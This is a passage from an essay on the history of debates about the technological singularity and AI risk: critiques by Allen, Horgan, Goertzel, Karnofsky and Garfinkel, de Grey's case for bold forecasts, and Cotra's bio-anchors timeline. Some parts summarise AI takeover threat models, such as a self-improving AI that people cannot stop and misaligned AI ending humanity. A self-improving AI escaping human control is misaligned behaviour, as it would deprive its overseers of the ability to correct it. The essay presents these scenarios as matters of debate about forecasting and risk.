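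Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves made the most careful of these outside criticisms in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* notes that the article came out in the week of a Singularity Summit in New York. Allen and Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day and disputed only that it was near. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain without understanding it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

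Most of Allen and Greaves's case concerned understanding the brain. In a passage that Kling quotes at length in *The Complexity Brake*, they argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the "complexity brake". A computer has billions of identical transistors, but evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for its own job, so Allen and Greaves expected neuroscience to get harder as it advanced.

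Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book whose title he was mocking, since he cited only an essay from 2001. Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, answered more usefully that scanning lets people model systems they do not understand. Engineers eventually made most of their progress by building large neural networks from scratch and training them without a theory of the brain, often without much understanding of how the finished networks worked. The complexity brake may well be real, but it slowed neuroscience far more than it slowed AI.

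### The charge of religion

Several of these critics also said that the advocates believed in the singularity for the wrong reasons, which is a different kind of argument. A belief held because it is comforting may still be true, so a critic has to show separately that it is false.

Lanier called the expected transformation an "eschatology", a doctrine about the end of the world. In a passage quoted in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008), he wrote that the distance between recognising a great metaphor and treating it as the only one was the distance "between humble science and dogmatic religion". He thought the dogma spread mainly because it got "a free ride" on powerful technologies whose makers were often "true believers" (the wording in the version on Edge).

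Transhumanists responded to the essay more favorably than one might expect. On the Extropians' mailing list, Dan Fabulich called it "a fantastically good piece of work". Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, was less impressed overall, but agreed that there was "an awful amount of badly thought out fluff" on the subject and admitted writing some of it.

IEEE Spectrum's 2008 editorial *Waiting for the Rapture* repeated the nickname "the rapture of the geeks", a reference to some Christians' belief that Jesus will carry the faithful off to heaven. Its main evidence of wishful thinking was the predicted dates for a conscious computer. It argued that people who feared death had no use for one four hundred years away, so they predicted one within about twenty-five. It also blamed science journalists for a "drumbeat" of credulous articles, which it said they could write without embarrassment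 because the leading singularitarians had impressive achievements, though usually in other fields.

The charge that a wish to escape death shaped the forecasts fits Kurzweil fairly well, since he said he was following an anti-ageing regimen to "live long enough to live forever". It does not fit Yudkowsky, who was seventeen when he wrote that human history would end in less than thirty years and could have expected to live well beyond that. Most of the dates came from a calculation about computer chips that anybody could repeat, whatever they felt about dying.

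Nordmann suspected that large collaborations led researchers to oversell their work. He argued that scientists are sceptical of extraordinary claims in their own fields, but in these collaborations they have to trust claims from other fields. Everyone also wants the joint project to sound exciting, so "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". He pointed to a 2002 report from the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce, which suggested that brain links could sometimes replace speech. He thought such claims did harm by drawing public debate away from the problems that technology was already causing.

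Horgan ended his essay by calling the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". Within days, Andrew Sullivan's popular blog, The Dish, quoted this ending in *The Singularity* (2008) and introduced it as Horgan's "bottom line". The insult was much easier to quote than the argument about firing rates. A year later Horgan went further and wrote of "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science".

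Some readers seem to have rejected the whole subject because of how its promoters sounded. The science writer Carl Zimmer, who quotes Horgan's remark in Scientific American, said that years of writing about the brain had given him "a strong immune defense against hype". When he went to hear the singularity's enthusiasts, he was tempted to reject all of it. In the comments on *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, a forum user recalls coming across the idea through Wikipedia's coverage of pseudoscience, in an article full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs. This reader immediately dismissed the singularity, while still believing that AI was achievable and would change the world. Something similar happened to one person's reputation when Horgan mistook Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

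These are only anecdotes, and both Zimmer and the forum user stayed interested enough to keep looking. But the anecdotes suggest how the damage could occur. People judged a varied group by its most famous member, so Kurzweil's confidence harmed writers who disagreed with him.

### Goertzel and the missing argument

The critics inside the movement did not object to strange ideas. Ben Goertzel, for example, was building an AGI himself and had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, which helped fund his OpenCog project in 2008. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) complained that the institute's central claim rested on an argument nobody had written down.

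The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a design that was provably safe would very probably bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and still had not found a clear argument for it, so he put one together himself from four claims:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
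- Human values are fragile, so an AI whose values were only roughly human might soon have no respect for them.
- Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- Such a takeoff will very probably end badly unless the AGI began with a provably friendly design.

Goertzel found the first claim plausible and doubted the rest. He thought human values were robust, since they had changed greatly through history. He accepted that a sudden takeoff was possible but expected gradual progress before it, which would give researchers time to study early systems. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, because a proof would depend on assumptions about physics and on a precise definition of safety that nobody had.

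His main complaint was that the institute had shown the disaster to be possible and then talked as if it were likely. The difference matters a lot when a conclusion depends on a chain of claims. If each of the four claims has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 41%. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, one would have to be about 97% sure of each claim.

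A quarrel had prompted this argument about truth. After Goertzel blogged about his AGI project, people influenced by the institute filled the comments with hopes that the project would fail. One, probably not a member of the institute, told him that anyone who went ahead without being certain it was safe was "committing the Holocaust". The institute most needed to persuade the people building AGI, but one of its supporters was accusing Goertzel of mass murder based on an argument he could not find in print.

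Goertzel also overreached in places. He listed Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil among the informed people who rejected the Scary Idea, but Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* later presented a more developed version of Yudkowsky's case.

### Karnofsky's review of the institute

Holden Karnofsky co-directed GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. In June 2010 he wrote on its blog that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor (GiveWell, 2010), but he planned to attend its next conference and was open to changing his mind. Two years later, after reading most of what the institute had published and talking at length to its supporters, he explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he still would not recommend it (Karnofsky, 2012).

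One of Holden Karnofsky's three objections to the Singularity Institute's reasoning concerned its hope of developing a theory of "Friendliness" that would let someone build a superintelligence with safe goals. He asked readers to imagine that the institute had succeeded, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if anyone switched the machine on. Cryptographers regularly prove systems secure and then discover a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. They can try again, but the institute's plan allowed for no experiments before the superintelligence was switched on.

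Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, but it does not drive the car. Karnofsky thought an AGI could work the same way, calculating which action would best achieve some aim and reporting it for people to consider, whereas an agent would carry out the action itself. Since nearly all software worked as a tool, he expected AGI to do so as well, and he thought the institute was encouraging the more dangerous design by planning for agents.

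He also found the institute's scenario far too specific. It required a sudden jump to AGI, and he thought that lesser AI systems might change the world so much beforehand that any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought there was more than a 90% chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. This was a very confident estimate, given that he also wrote that we know very little about the future course of AI.

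Karnofsky also argued that the organisation should have won more impressive endorsements if its arguments were as good and as important as it said. Its two famous supporters, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, did not seem to share its views. Its staff believed themselves unusually rational but had few achievements to show for it, and they seemed to blame disagreement on other people's poor reasoning when they should have been improving their own arguments. Someone had also stolen $118,803 from the institute in 2009, 22% of that year's budget.

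Some supporters argued that the stakes justified a donation even if the institute had only a tiny chance of success. Karnofsky rejected this argument and noted that the institute's leading figures, including Yudkowsky, did too. They believed people should support the institute because its arguments were strong, so weak arguments were a serious problem by its own standards.

Muehlhauser, who had recently become the Singularity Institute's executive director, conceded that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, "or incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled that when he telephoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had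 known it.

Yudkowsky allowed that tools might be somewhat safer, but he still thought that most ways of specifying a powerful AI's task were lethal, and that calling the program a tool would not make the mathematics much easier to get right. A systems administrator in the same discussion raised a more practical objection. He routinely wrote programs that answered a question, and once they had proved reliable he let them act on their own to save trouble. AI companies later did the same, moving from chatbots that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks, so Karnofsky was right that tools would come first but wrong to expect people to stop there.

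His review is the clearest case of poor argument harming the institute, which missed out on a recommendation from GiveWell and the donations that would have followed. But the poor argument did not turn him against the cause. He called reducing the risk of human extinction a promising area for charity, and advised donors who cared about it to put money aside for better organisations. He later changed his mind about much of this.

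### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die from misaligned AI and could hope only to "die with dignity". It frightened a number of people, some of whom believed it largely because he did. In response, Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had thought about the risk for a long time. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percentage terms, which he called extremely high.

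He gave six examples of overconfidence or a failure to admit it. Two were old predictions that had clearly failed: that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably kill everyone, and that the institute's small team might build a superhuman AI by about the same year.

The third came from a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a small team of programmers, much like the AGI projects of the day, to combine some deep new insights with published science and write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, leading to an intelligence explosion. He described this with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", meaning the data and knowledge that a system has to acquire.

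Yudkowsky had several reasons for thinking that insight mattered more. The human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, so the design of a brain cannot be very long. The principles neuroscientists had worked out did not look complicated compared with a computer's operating system. Natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but contribute nothing to science, which suggested to him that a small improvement in design can make an enormous difference.

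Garfinkel thought this was weak support for such an extreme forecast. Even if a program of ten million lines could produce a human-level mind, it might need a huge amount of computing power to learn anything, and progress would then be limited by computing power rather than insight. The chimpanzee argument has a similar gap, because evolution produced the human design only through trial and error on vast numbers of brains over millions of years. Progress since 2008 has favoured Hanson on this point, as the leading AI systems come from companies with enormous data centres. But Garfinkel notes that Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering facts and rules by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

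Garfinkel's account is unfair to Yudkowsky in one detail. In the main text, he writes that Yudkowsky suggested economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of 10²⁰, in not much more than a week. But a footnote shows that Yudkowsky said this "doesn't sound right" except at the very end, after the AI had acquired nanotechnology, and that some years of development would come first. Garfinkel adds, correctly, that even ten orders of magnitude would be an extreme prediction, but readers who skip the footnotes will think Yudkowsky made a wilder claim than he did.

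By the early 2010s, Yudkowsky put the chance of AI doom at around 50% and wrote as if the argument for it were nearly conclusive. Garfinkel thought the argument had large gaps, mainly because it relied on a very sudden takeoff, which many researchers had since come to doubt.

Yudkowsky later emphasised "coherence arguments". These start from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose preferences obey certain consistency rules acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some quantity, called its utility. An agent that breaks the rules can lose out needlessly, so a highly capable AI should obey them, and one might conclude that it will pursue a goal single-mindedly. But any behaviour fits some utility function, as Karnofsky had remarked about Google Maps, so the theorem is of little use for predicting what an AI will do. Garfinkel credited the alignment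 researcher Rohin Shah with the objection that persuaded him.

The last complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account. He had written about his early mistakes, but mostly to explain why he had been slow to see the danger of AI.

Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" in a heading and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He defended the selection by saying that Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the post.

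Nearly all of Garfinkel's argument concerns truth, and he mentions reputation only in a short list of harms and a footnote. He thought that very high estimates of doom, without a clear justification, lead some people to dismiss the whole concern and can make the people who hold them look irrational or "cultish". In his view, speakers on strange subjects are often taken more seriously if they express real uncertainty. He offered no evidence for this beyond his own impression. He also said that nobody should understate their fears to make a better impression, because dishonesty is "corrosive". His advice was to avoid overestimating the risk, so it doesn't help someone who has weighed the evidence carefully and still believes that doom is nearly certain.

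### The replies to Garfinkel

Defenders of Yudkowsky first objected that the evidence was old. He was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology prediction, and one commenter compared using it to digging up an old school essay. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. The institute had also called its AI forecast "only a guess".

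Garfinkel replied that old forecasts are the most useful ones for this purpose, because enough time has passed to see how they turned out. He had also argued in the post that the early fear of nanotechnology closely resembled the later fear of AI, since in both cases Yudkowsky was far more certain of imminent disaster than nearly everyone else. Yudkowsky's disavowal is a reason to believe he learned something, but it doesn't remove the predictions from his record. It also doesn't cover everything, since in 2005 he wrote the notice saying that a few brilliant people might be enough to build an AI, and he was twenty-nine when he debated Hanson.

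The objection to the selection is stronger. Only two of the six examples are predictions that had plainly failed. Many researchers still accepted the arguments in the next three, and Yudkowsky could not be expected to admit errors he did not believe he had made. Calibration depends on how often a person is right as well as wrong, so a list of failures alone cannot measure it. The examples can show that Yudkowsky has sometimes been very confident and wrong, which is enough to undermine the case for believing him on his word alone.

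Yudkowsky had also said more about his early forecasts than Garfinkel acknowledged. In a 2021 essay, written partly as a dialogue, he brought up "a certain teenaged futurist" who had declared in 1999 that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020, with a nanotechnological war before 2015. He treated the forecast as a clear mistake, but said in his defense that almost nobody in 1999 put probability distributions on such things. However, his own *Plan to Singularity*, from January 2000, had given one for nanotechnology.

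Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, answered that originality matters more than calibration in a new field. Garfinkel did not dispute that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but he held to his main point that having important ideas is different from giving reliable probabilities. Most people in the discussion already took the risk seriously, so they needed to know whether it was nearer 5% or 99%. Garfinkel also recommended a new post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which set out specific agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky, and said it was more useful overall than his own.

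Shah showed how much the value of other work could depend on the probability that AI kills everyone. If that probability is 99.99%, preventing a deadly pandemic can save humanity's future in only one case out of 10,000, so by that measure work against pandemics is worth a ten-thousandth of what it would be if AI were harmless. If the probability is below 50%, the work keeps more than half its value. A donor who accepted the 99.99% figure would therefore have good reason to stop funding almost anything except AI safety. Shah had heard the figure only second-hand, however, and was not certain that it was Yudkowsky's real view.

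## The case that bold claims were needed to win attention

Defenders of the early advocates answer that caution has drawbacks too. Writers with no failed predictions may have said nothing new, and nobody can check a forecast that something will happen "eventually". A danger can arrive before the evidence for it does, and vivid, simple claims attract more people and money than heavily qualified ones. These are all reasons to speak early and plainly. Only the last could justify overclaiming, and only if the benefits of exaggerating outweigh the later harm.

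### Originality and the "price of entry"

In the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Richard Ngo objected to judging Yudkowsky by a list of failures. He wrote that breaking ground in a new field is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought that people with cleaner records had mostly kept them by making no big claims, largely because they lacked the early insights.

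Counting errors rewards people who say little, but there are fairer ways to score forecasts. One is the Brier score, a standard measure that squares the gap between each stated probability and the result (1 if the thing happens, 0 if it doesn't), then averages the squares over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Chance given to each idea | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded | 30% | 0.21 |
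| Dismissive | 1% | 0.29 |
| Enthusiastic | 90% | 0.57 |

A critic could embarrass the open-minded forecaster by listing seven failed ideas that the forecaster took seriously, but that forecaster still does better than the dismissive one. The enthusiast took the same ideas seriously and does worst. A pioneer has to take seriously some ideas that will fail, but doesn't have to be sure of them in advance.

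Bostrom's career supports this. He did about as much as Yudkowsky to develop the case for worrying about alignment, and his 1998 article was the most carefully qualified of the early forecasts. One commenter called Yudkowsky the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk between 2004 and 2014, but then said Bostrom had probably been slightly better.

Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was prone to overconfidence and did not defend it, but he did offer a subtler defence of speakers who sound too sure. People can report where their own reasoning leads, or a final estimate that also allows for everyone who disagrees with them. If they report only the second, they defer to people who are themselves deferring, and original reasoning drops out of the discussion. This is a good reason to state one's own view at full strength, but not to present it as a final estimate. Someone can say "my argument gives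 90%, but many able people reject it, so I would bet at 50%" without overclaiming.

Garfinkel held that originality and reliable probabilities are different virtues. The first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory, he argued, is not necessarily the best judge of whether it did. He added that pioneers may be attached to their theories, and that one way to be early is to be overconfident and believe something before the evidence supports it. He thought that people who first dismiss an idea and later accept it, such as Karnofsky, have shown some willingness to change their minds.

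### How much an exact number matters

Ngo also doubted that exact probabilities matter much. He thought the main reason to follow a thinker was to learn which ideas deserve attention. Rohin Shah replied that this might suit researchers, but that people need the numbers if they have to make decisions now.

Ngo answered that even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice what they should be, this would rarely change whether a funder made a grant. Shah then brought up his pandemic example, in which pandemic work keeps only a ten-thousandth of its value if the chance of doom is 99.99%. Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95%, and that the 99.99% figure assumed there would be no "miracles". At 95%, the work would keep a twentieth of its value, five hundred times as much as at 99.99%.

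Ngo tried to show that such gaps shrink in practice. He took one of Shah's examples, an organisation to help with Yudkowsky's health problems, and assumed that its value depended on whether Yudkowsky was right about a few key claims. If Yudkowsky gave those claims a 90% chance and Ngo gave them 10%, the two would value the organisation very differently. But a sensible donor would halve Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, give the result 30% of the weight, and give Ngo's figure the rest:

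0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

This is only about twice Ngo's own estimate. Shah thought the method was plainly wrong, because the chance that a project's supporters are right doesn't measure how much good the project does. If one person gave the supporters of treating intestinal worms a 70% chance of being right and another gave them 50%, Ngo's method would make the treatment 1.4 times as valuable to the first person as to the second, regardless of what else the money could buy.

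Ngo then clarified that he wanted donors to divide their resources among several worldviews, according to how much they trusted each. Shah agreed that this was reasonable, but noted that reducing the weight on one worldview from 0.5 to 0.3 would still move a fifth of the money. Shah's argument is the stronger one for funders. Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to read him, but a donor who takes an inflated probability from him may still misspend a lot of money.

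### Dates that people can check

Because Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030, readers could find out that he was wrong, which they never could if he had said only that superintelligence would come "eventually". A date can therefore be more honest than a vague statement that sounds more modest.

Yudkowsky once had T-shirts with years on them, but by 2021 he considered naming particular years harmful to clear thinking. He also feared that any probabilities he wrote down would be worse than the intuitions behind them. He may be right about his own thinking, but his intuitions are very hard for anyone else to test without stated years or probabilities.

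Yudkowsky has nevertheless made a bet with a deadline. The economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100 in advance, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended. The bet is only a rough measure of Yudkowsky's beliefs, since he has the use of the money in the meantime, but both men know what would count as losing.

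Even a forecast with a date can be impossible to prove wrong if it depends on funding. Aubrey de Grey, the best-known campaigner for a medical end to ageing, devised Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), a plan to keep people young by repairing several kinds of molecular and cellular damage. In *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (2006), he estimated that the treatments might take a decade to develop in mice, given enough funding, and perhaps another couple of decades in people. If the funding never arrives, nobody can show that he was wrong. The same is true of the Singularity Institute's 2001 forecast, because the institute said that its dates depended heavily on money.

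De Grey has more recently predicted that the first therapies to add a few decades of healthy life will arrive in 12 to 15 years. In 2006 he expected something more ambitious, treatments that would make death from ageing about as rare as death from bacterial infections, so it is hard to say whether his forecast has slipped. Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years* points out that people would then need at least another ten to twenty years to learn how the therapies affected lifespan. A forecast therefore attracts attention when it is announced, possibly decades before anyone can test it.

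Accountability is therefore a reason to give a date, a probability, the conditions attached and a description of what would count as success. It does not justify exaggeration, because when an exaggerated forecast fails, nobody learns whether the speaker's real beliefs were accurate.

### Acting before the evidence is in

A person who waits for certainty about a danger is choosing to do nothing in the meantime. The invented forecaster is again a useful example. At the end of 2000, he or she gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2015 and, on the same figures, a 45% chance by the end of 2025. Suppose that researchers need fifteen years to learn how to make such a system safe. If they start at once, there is a 25% chance that AGI arrives before they finish. If they first wait ten years for better evidence, the chance rises to 45%.

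This forecaster can argue for starting immediately without claiming that AGI is likely within the decade. The argument depends on early research being useful, which Karnofsky doubted in his 2012 review. If he was right, waiting would have done less harm than the calculation suggests.

De Grey puts deaths from ageing at about 110,000 a day, so by his calculation, bringing a cure forward by one day would save that many people. But knowing that a problem is urgent is not enough to decide what to do about it. In 2000, Yudkowsky argued for building superintelligence as fast as possible because he feared nanotechnology. He later concluded that doing so was the greater danger. Garfinkel worried that someone convinced of imminent doom might do something drastic and harmful. When people have to choose between risky courses of action, exaggerating a danger can lead them to choose the wrong course.

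### De Grey's case for naming a date

De Grey gives the most explicit defence of bold public forecasts. In *The duty of biogerontologists to discuss time frames publicly* (2004), he argued that most people fear profound change and put off thinking about it for as long as they can. Gerontologists, he said, allow this by refusing to say when treatments for ageing might arrive. The public then assumes that nothing will happen, so governments provide little money and research goes slowly. He thought this reticence was fine in pure science but irresponsible in medicine, where delay kills people. He also argued that forecasts would encourage governments to plan ahead, so that everyone could get the treatments when they arrived.

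In *The Quest for Indefinite Life III*, an essay on the website The Rational Argumentator, he calls the funding problem a "triangular log-jam". He hoped to break it with private money and publicity, and this was one purpose of the Methuselah Mouse Prize, a competition to extend the lives of mice.

De Grey was still making the argument two decades later. In Green Prophet's *Why Scientists Don't Make Predictions* (2025), he describes asking for money from a donor who wants to know how soon the research will produce results. He says a scientist who replies that research is unpredictable looks like someone who enjoys the work and expects it to be futile. "If you don't make a prediction at all, you have no credibility at all", he says.

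But the answer de Grey recommends giving the donor is a 50% chance of a given amount of progress, in a given time, for a given amount of money. This supports stating one's real uncertainty in numbers, but it doesn't justify inflating them. Neither does his other argument, that a politician who thinks the chance of defeating ageing is zero will multiply the benefits by zero, however large they are. A modest, honest estimate solves that problem. If success would repay the cost a hundred times over, a 10% chance makes the expected return ten times the cost.

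De Grey has often given such numbers. In Fight Aging!'s *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey*, he puts the odds of success within 20 to 25 years at about even, with at least a 10% chance that it will take another hundred years. He has also made claims that newspapers can report without the odds. In the abstract of *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006), he suggests that SENS may be feasible enough to give "many people alive today" four-digit lifespans. A Times Higher Education article about him was headlined "Do you want to live to be 800?"

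### What the gerontologists answered

Some gerontologists had seen the danger of raising false hopes before de Grey published his argument. Le Bourg (2000), in *Gerontologists and the media in a time of gerontology expansion*, urged colleagues to be careful with journalists for this reason. One of his examples was the idea that half of all people would live to 150 by 2100.

In November 2005 more than two dozen researchers replied to de Grey in EMBO Reports, which had published an essay by him earlier that year. They objected that none of the treatments in SENS had ever lengthened the life of any organism. De Grey had already answered this objection in his essay. Nobody expects a windscreen or a carburettor to move when someone pours petrol on it, he wrote, and its failure to move doesn't show how the assembled car will run. This is a fair point about machines, but it also means that failures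 of individual treatments can never count against the plan. He could later cite an American study that lengthened the lives of mice with one kind of repair.

The dispute soon became a public contest, with a $20,000 prize for anyone who could convince an independent panel that SENS had no merit. In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, Estep (2006) saw a risk in leaving the verdict to non-experts, who do not understand some of the finer scientific details. He and his colleagues also argued that no clear line divides legitimate science from pseudoscience. In a letter to Times Higher Education, the gerontologist Richard Faragher called de Grey "long on hyperbole and short on science" and complained that his publicity damaged the field and drew attention away from real results.

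In *Stop Making SENS*, Bret Weinstein, then a doctoral student in biology, noted that de Grey had told colleagues that optimism tends to bring in money. De Grey was "careful not to suggest deception", Weinstein wrote, but anyone who mixes science with the financial value of optimism invites questions about motive. Weinstein suspected self-deception, which makes people more persuasive because they show no signs of lying. He also quoted the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton, who thought universities staffed gerontology departments with "congenital optimists" to please ageing donors. If Hamilton was right, money can make a field overconfident even when no one exaggerates, because donors select the people who already believe the most.

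De Grey's critics were not right about everything. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (2025) treats his plan as one of two especially relevant frameworks for understanding ageing as several connected processes. This is evidence of the originality Ngo valued, but it does not make de Grey's dates more reliable.

### Whether exaggeration pays

De Grey's best evidence that bold forecasts attract money is the American "war on cancer" of the 1970s. Cancer researchers said publicly that they expected quick progress, the government greatly increased their funding, and most of the cures did not arrive on time. De Grey says that nobody ever cut the funding because of the missed dates. Green Prophet turns this into the false claim that the National Cancer Institute's budget has never fallen from one year to the next. It fell in 2013, for example, when automatic cuts hit most US federal spending.

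Even the careful version of de Grey's argument proves less than he needs. He accepts that ageing research struggles partly because politicians have watched their parents die of particular diseases rather than of ageing, and cancer research would have had that advantage without any forecasts. As far as de Grey says, the cancer researchers were also sincere, so their success shows that optimism can raise money, not that exaggeration raises more than an honest estimate would. If missed dates really have no consequences, naming a date does little to hold anyone to account, so de Grey cannot easily use both arguments.

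The effect of a bold claim also depends on the audience, since a claim that brings in a donor can lose a grant. De Grey raises money mainly from philanthropists, who like ambition. Most of his colleagues depend on government grants, which other scientists award. He says these reviewers never have enough money and look for reasons to refuse, and an "irresponsible" remark on television gives them an easy one.

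The early AI advocates faced a similar split. They needed money and recruits, which their advocacy eventually brought, but they also needed to persuade the researchers who were building AI. Shah said he had heard several machine-learning researchers dismiss the whole subject as something like "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky".

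## The case that cautious respectability was the larger error

Yudkowsky thinks that careful, well-funded people also did serious damage by making the danger from AI sound distant and fairly small. He made this charge online on 20 December 2025 in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), and asked anyone with better information to refute it. He aimed it mainly at Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, but also at the Oxford branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. He believed that both groups had put AGI too far in the future, underrated the chance that it would kill everyone, and promoted these views "at the expense of saner beliefs".

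His examples were two reports by Open Philanthropy staff. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated a median date for transformative AI about thirty years away, and in 2021 Joe Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. These figures carried weight because of Open Philanthropy's wealth. In *Biological Anchors*, a review of Cotra's report, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the foundation had $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field.

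Yudkowsky compared the situation to a ship that has hit an iceberg. Someone is yelling at the passengers to get to the lifeboats, and a few are starting to listen. Then somebody in a much more expensive suit announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week. If the comparison is fair, the moderate warning was worse than silence because it competed with the urgent one.

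### How Cotra reached 2050

Cotra's method was a more elaborate version of the calculation Moravec and Bostrom made in the 1990s. They estimated when a computer would be as powerful as a brain, while she estimated when somebody would be able and willing to pay to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ calculations. Nobody knew how many it would take to train a transformative AI, so Cotra made six estimates from biological comparisons and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

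| Comparison | Calculations needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one human brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network that waits weeks or years for feedback | 10³⁸ | 15% |
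| Everything that all animal brains did during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these would be enough. She then projected that the number of calculations needed would fall as researchers found better algorithms, while the number a company could afford would rise as chips got cheaper and budgets grew. This gave the two a 50% chance of meeting by about 2050.

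*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) found that most of this had held up well, including her forecast of the boom in data centres. Her main mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, her assumptions implied that the effective computing power behind the best AI systems would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander estimated that it had to grow by about twelve powers of ten, which takes about twenty-two years at the slower rate and about twelve at the faster one. As with the forecasts of the 1990s, an error in the growth rate mattered far more than an error in the biology.

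Yudkowsky suspects that beliefs like Cotra's drifted towards what "plays well with our funders and friends". This could have happened in one part of her calculation, the rate of algorithmic progress, but her assumption there looks more like the result of a shortage of data than of a wish to please. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had found in 2020 that the computing needed for a standard image-recognition task halved every sixteen months. Cotra assumed a halving time of two to three and a half years because she thought researchers would progress more slowly on a goal they could not measure directly. Even at the sixteen-month rate, the same progress would have taken about eighteen years, so her adjustment explains only about a third of the error. She also told readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

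*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, criticizes the method itself. Multiplying rough guesses can work surprisingly well. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the answer will typically be off by less than a factor of five. But this only works if every guess is roughly right about something relevant. In Cotra's evolutionary estimate, more than 90% of the computing happens in nematode worms, whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build an AI. The post compares this to an economist advising a prime minister with a forecast that allows for both the Second Coming and the arrival of helpful aliens. The two may cancel out in the average, but including them is still a reason to doubt the rest of the forecast.

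Alexander answers that the estimates barely change if one keeps only the most plausible comparison. So the comparison with worms did not make the estimated date late, but it also added little except length, which can impress people. A commenter on the reply wrote that any bureaucracy can get a 169-page report whose author sincerely reaches a conclusion that "doesn't shock the bureaucracy".

Yudkowsky criticised the report at the time because he distrusted its comparisons and expected a new approach to AI to make them irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such approach has appeared, although according to the LessWrong reply, the recent practice of letting models reason for longer before they answer counts as one. Yudkowsky's more general argument was better. He argued that either the current approach would succeed before the 2050s or people would find a quicker one, so Cotra's date was too late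 in both cases.

Her forecast hasn't failed yet. Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky, pointed out that she had defined transformative AI as software that would raise the world economy's growth to 20% or 30% a year. Barnett still expects growth to reach that rate in about 2045.

### How Carlsmith reached 5%

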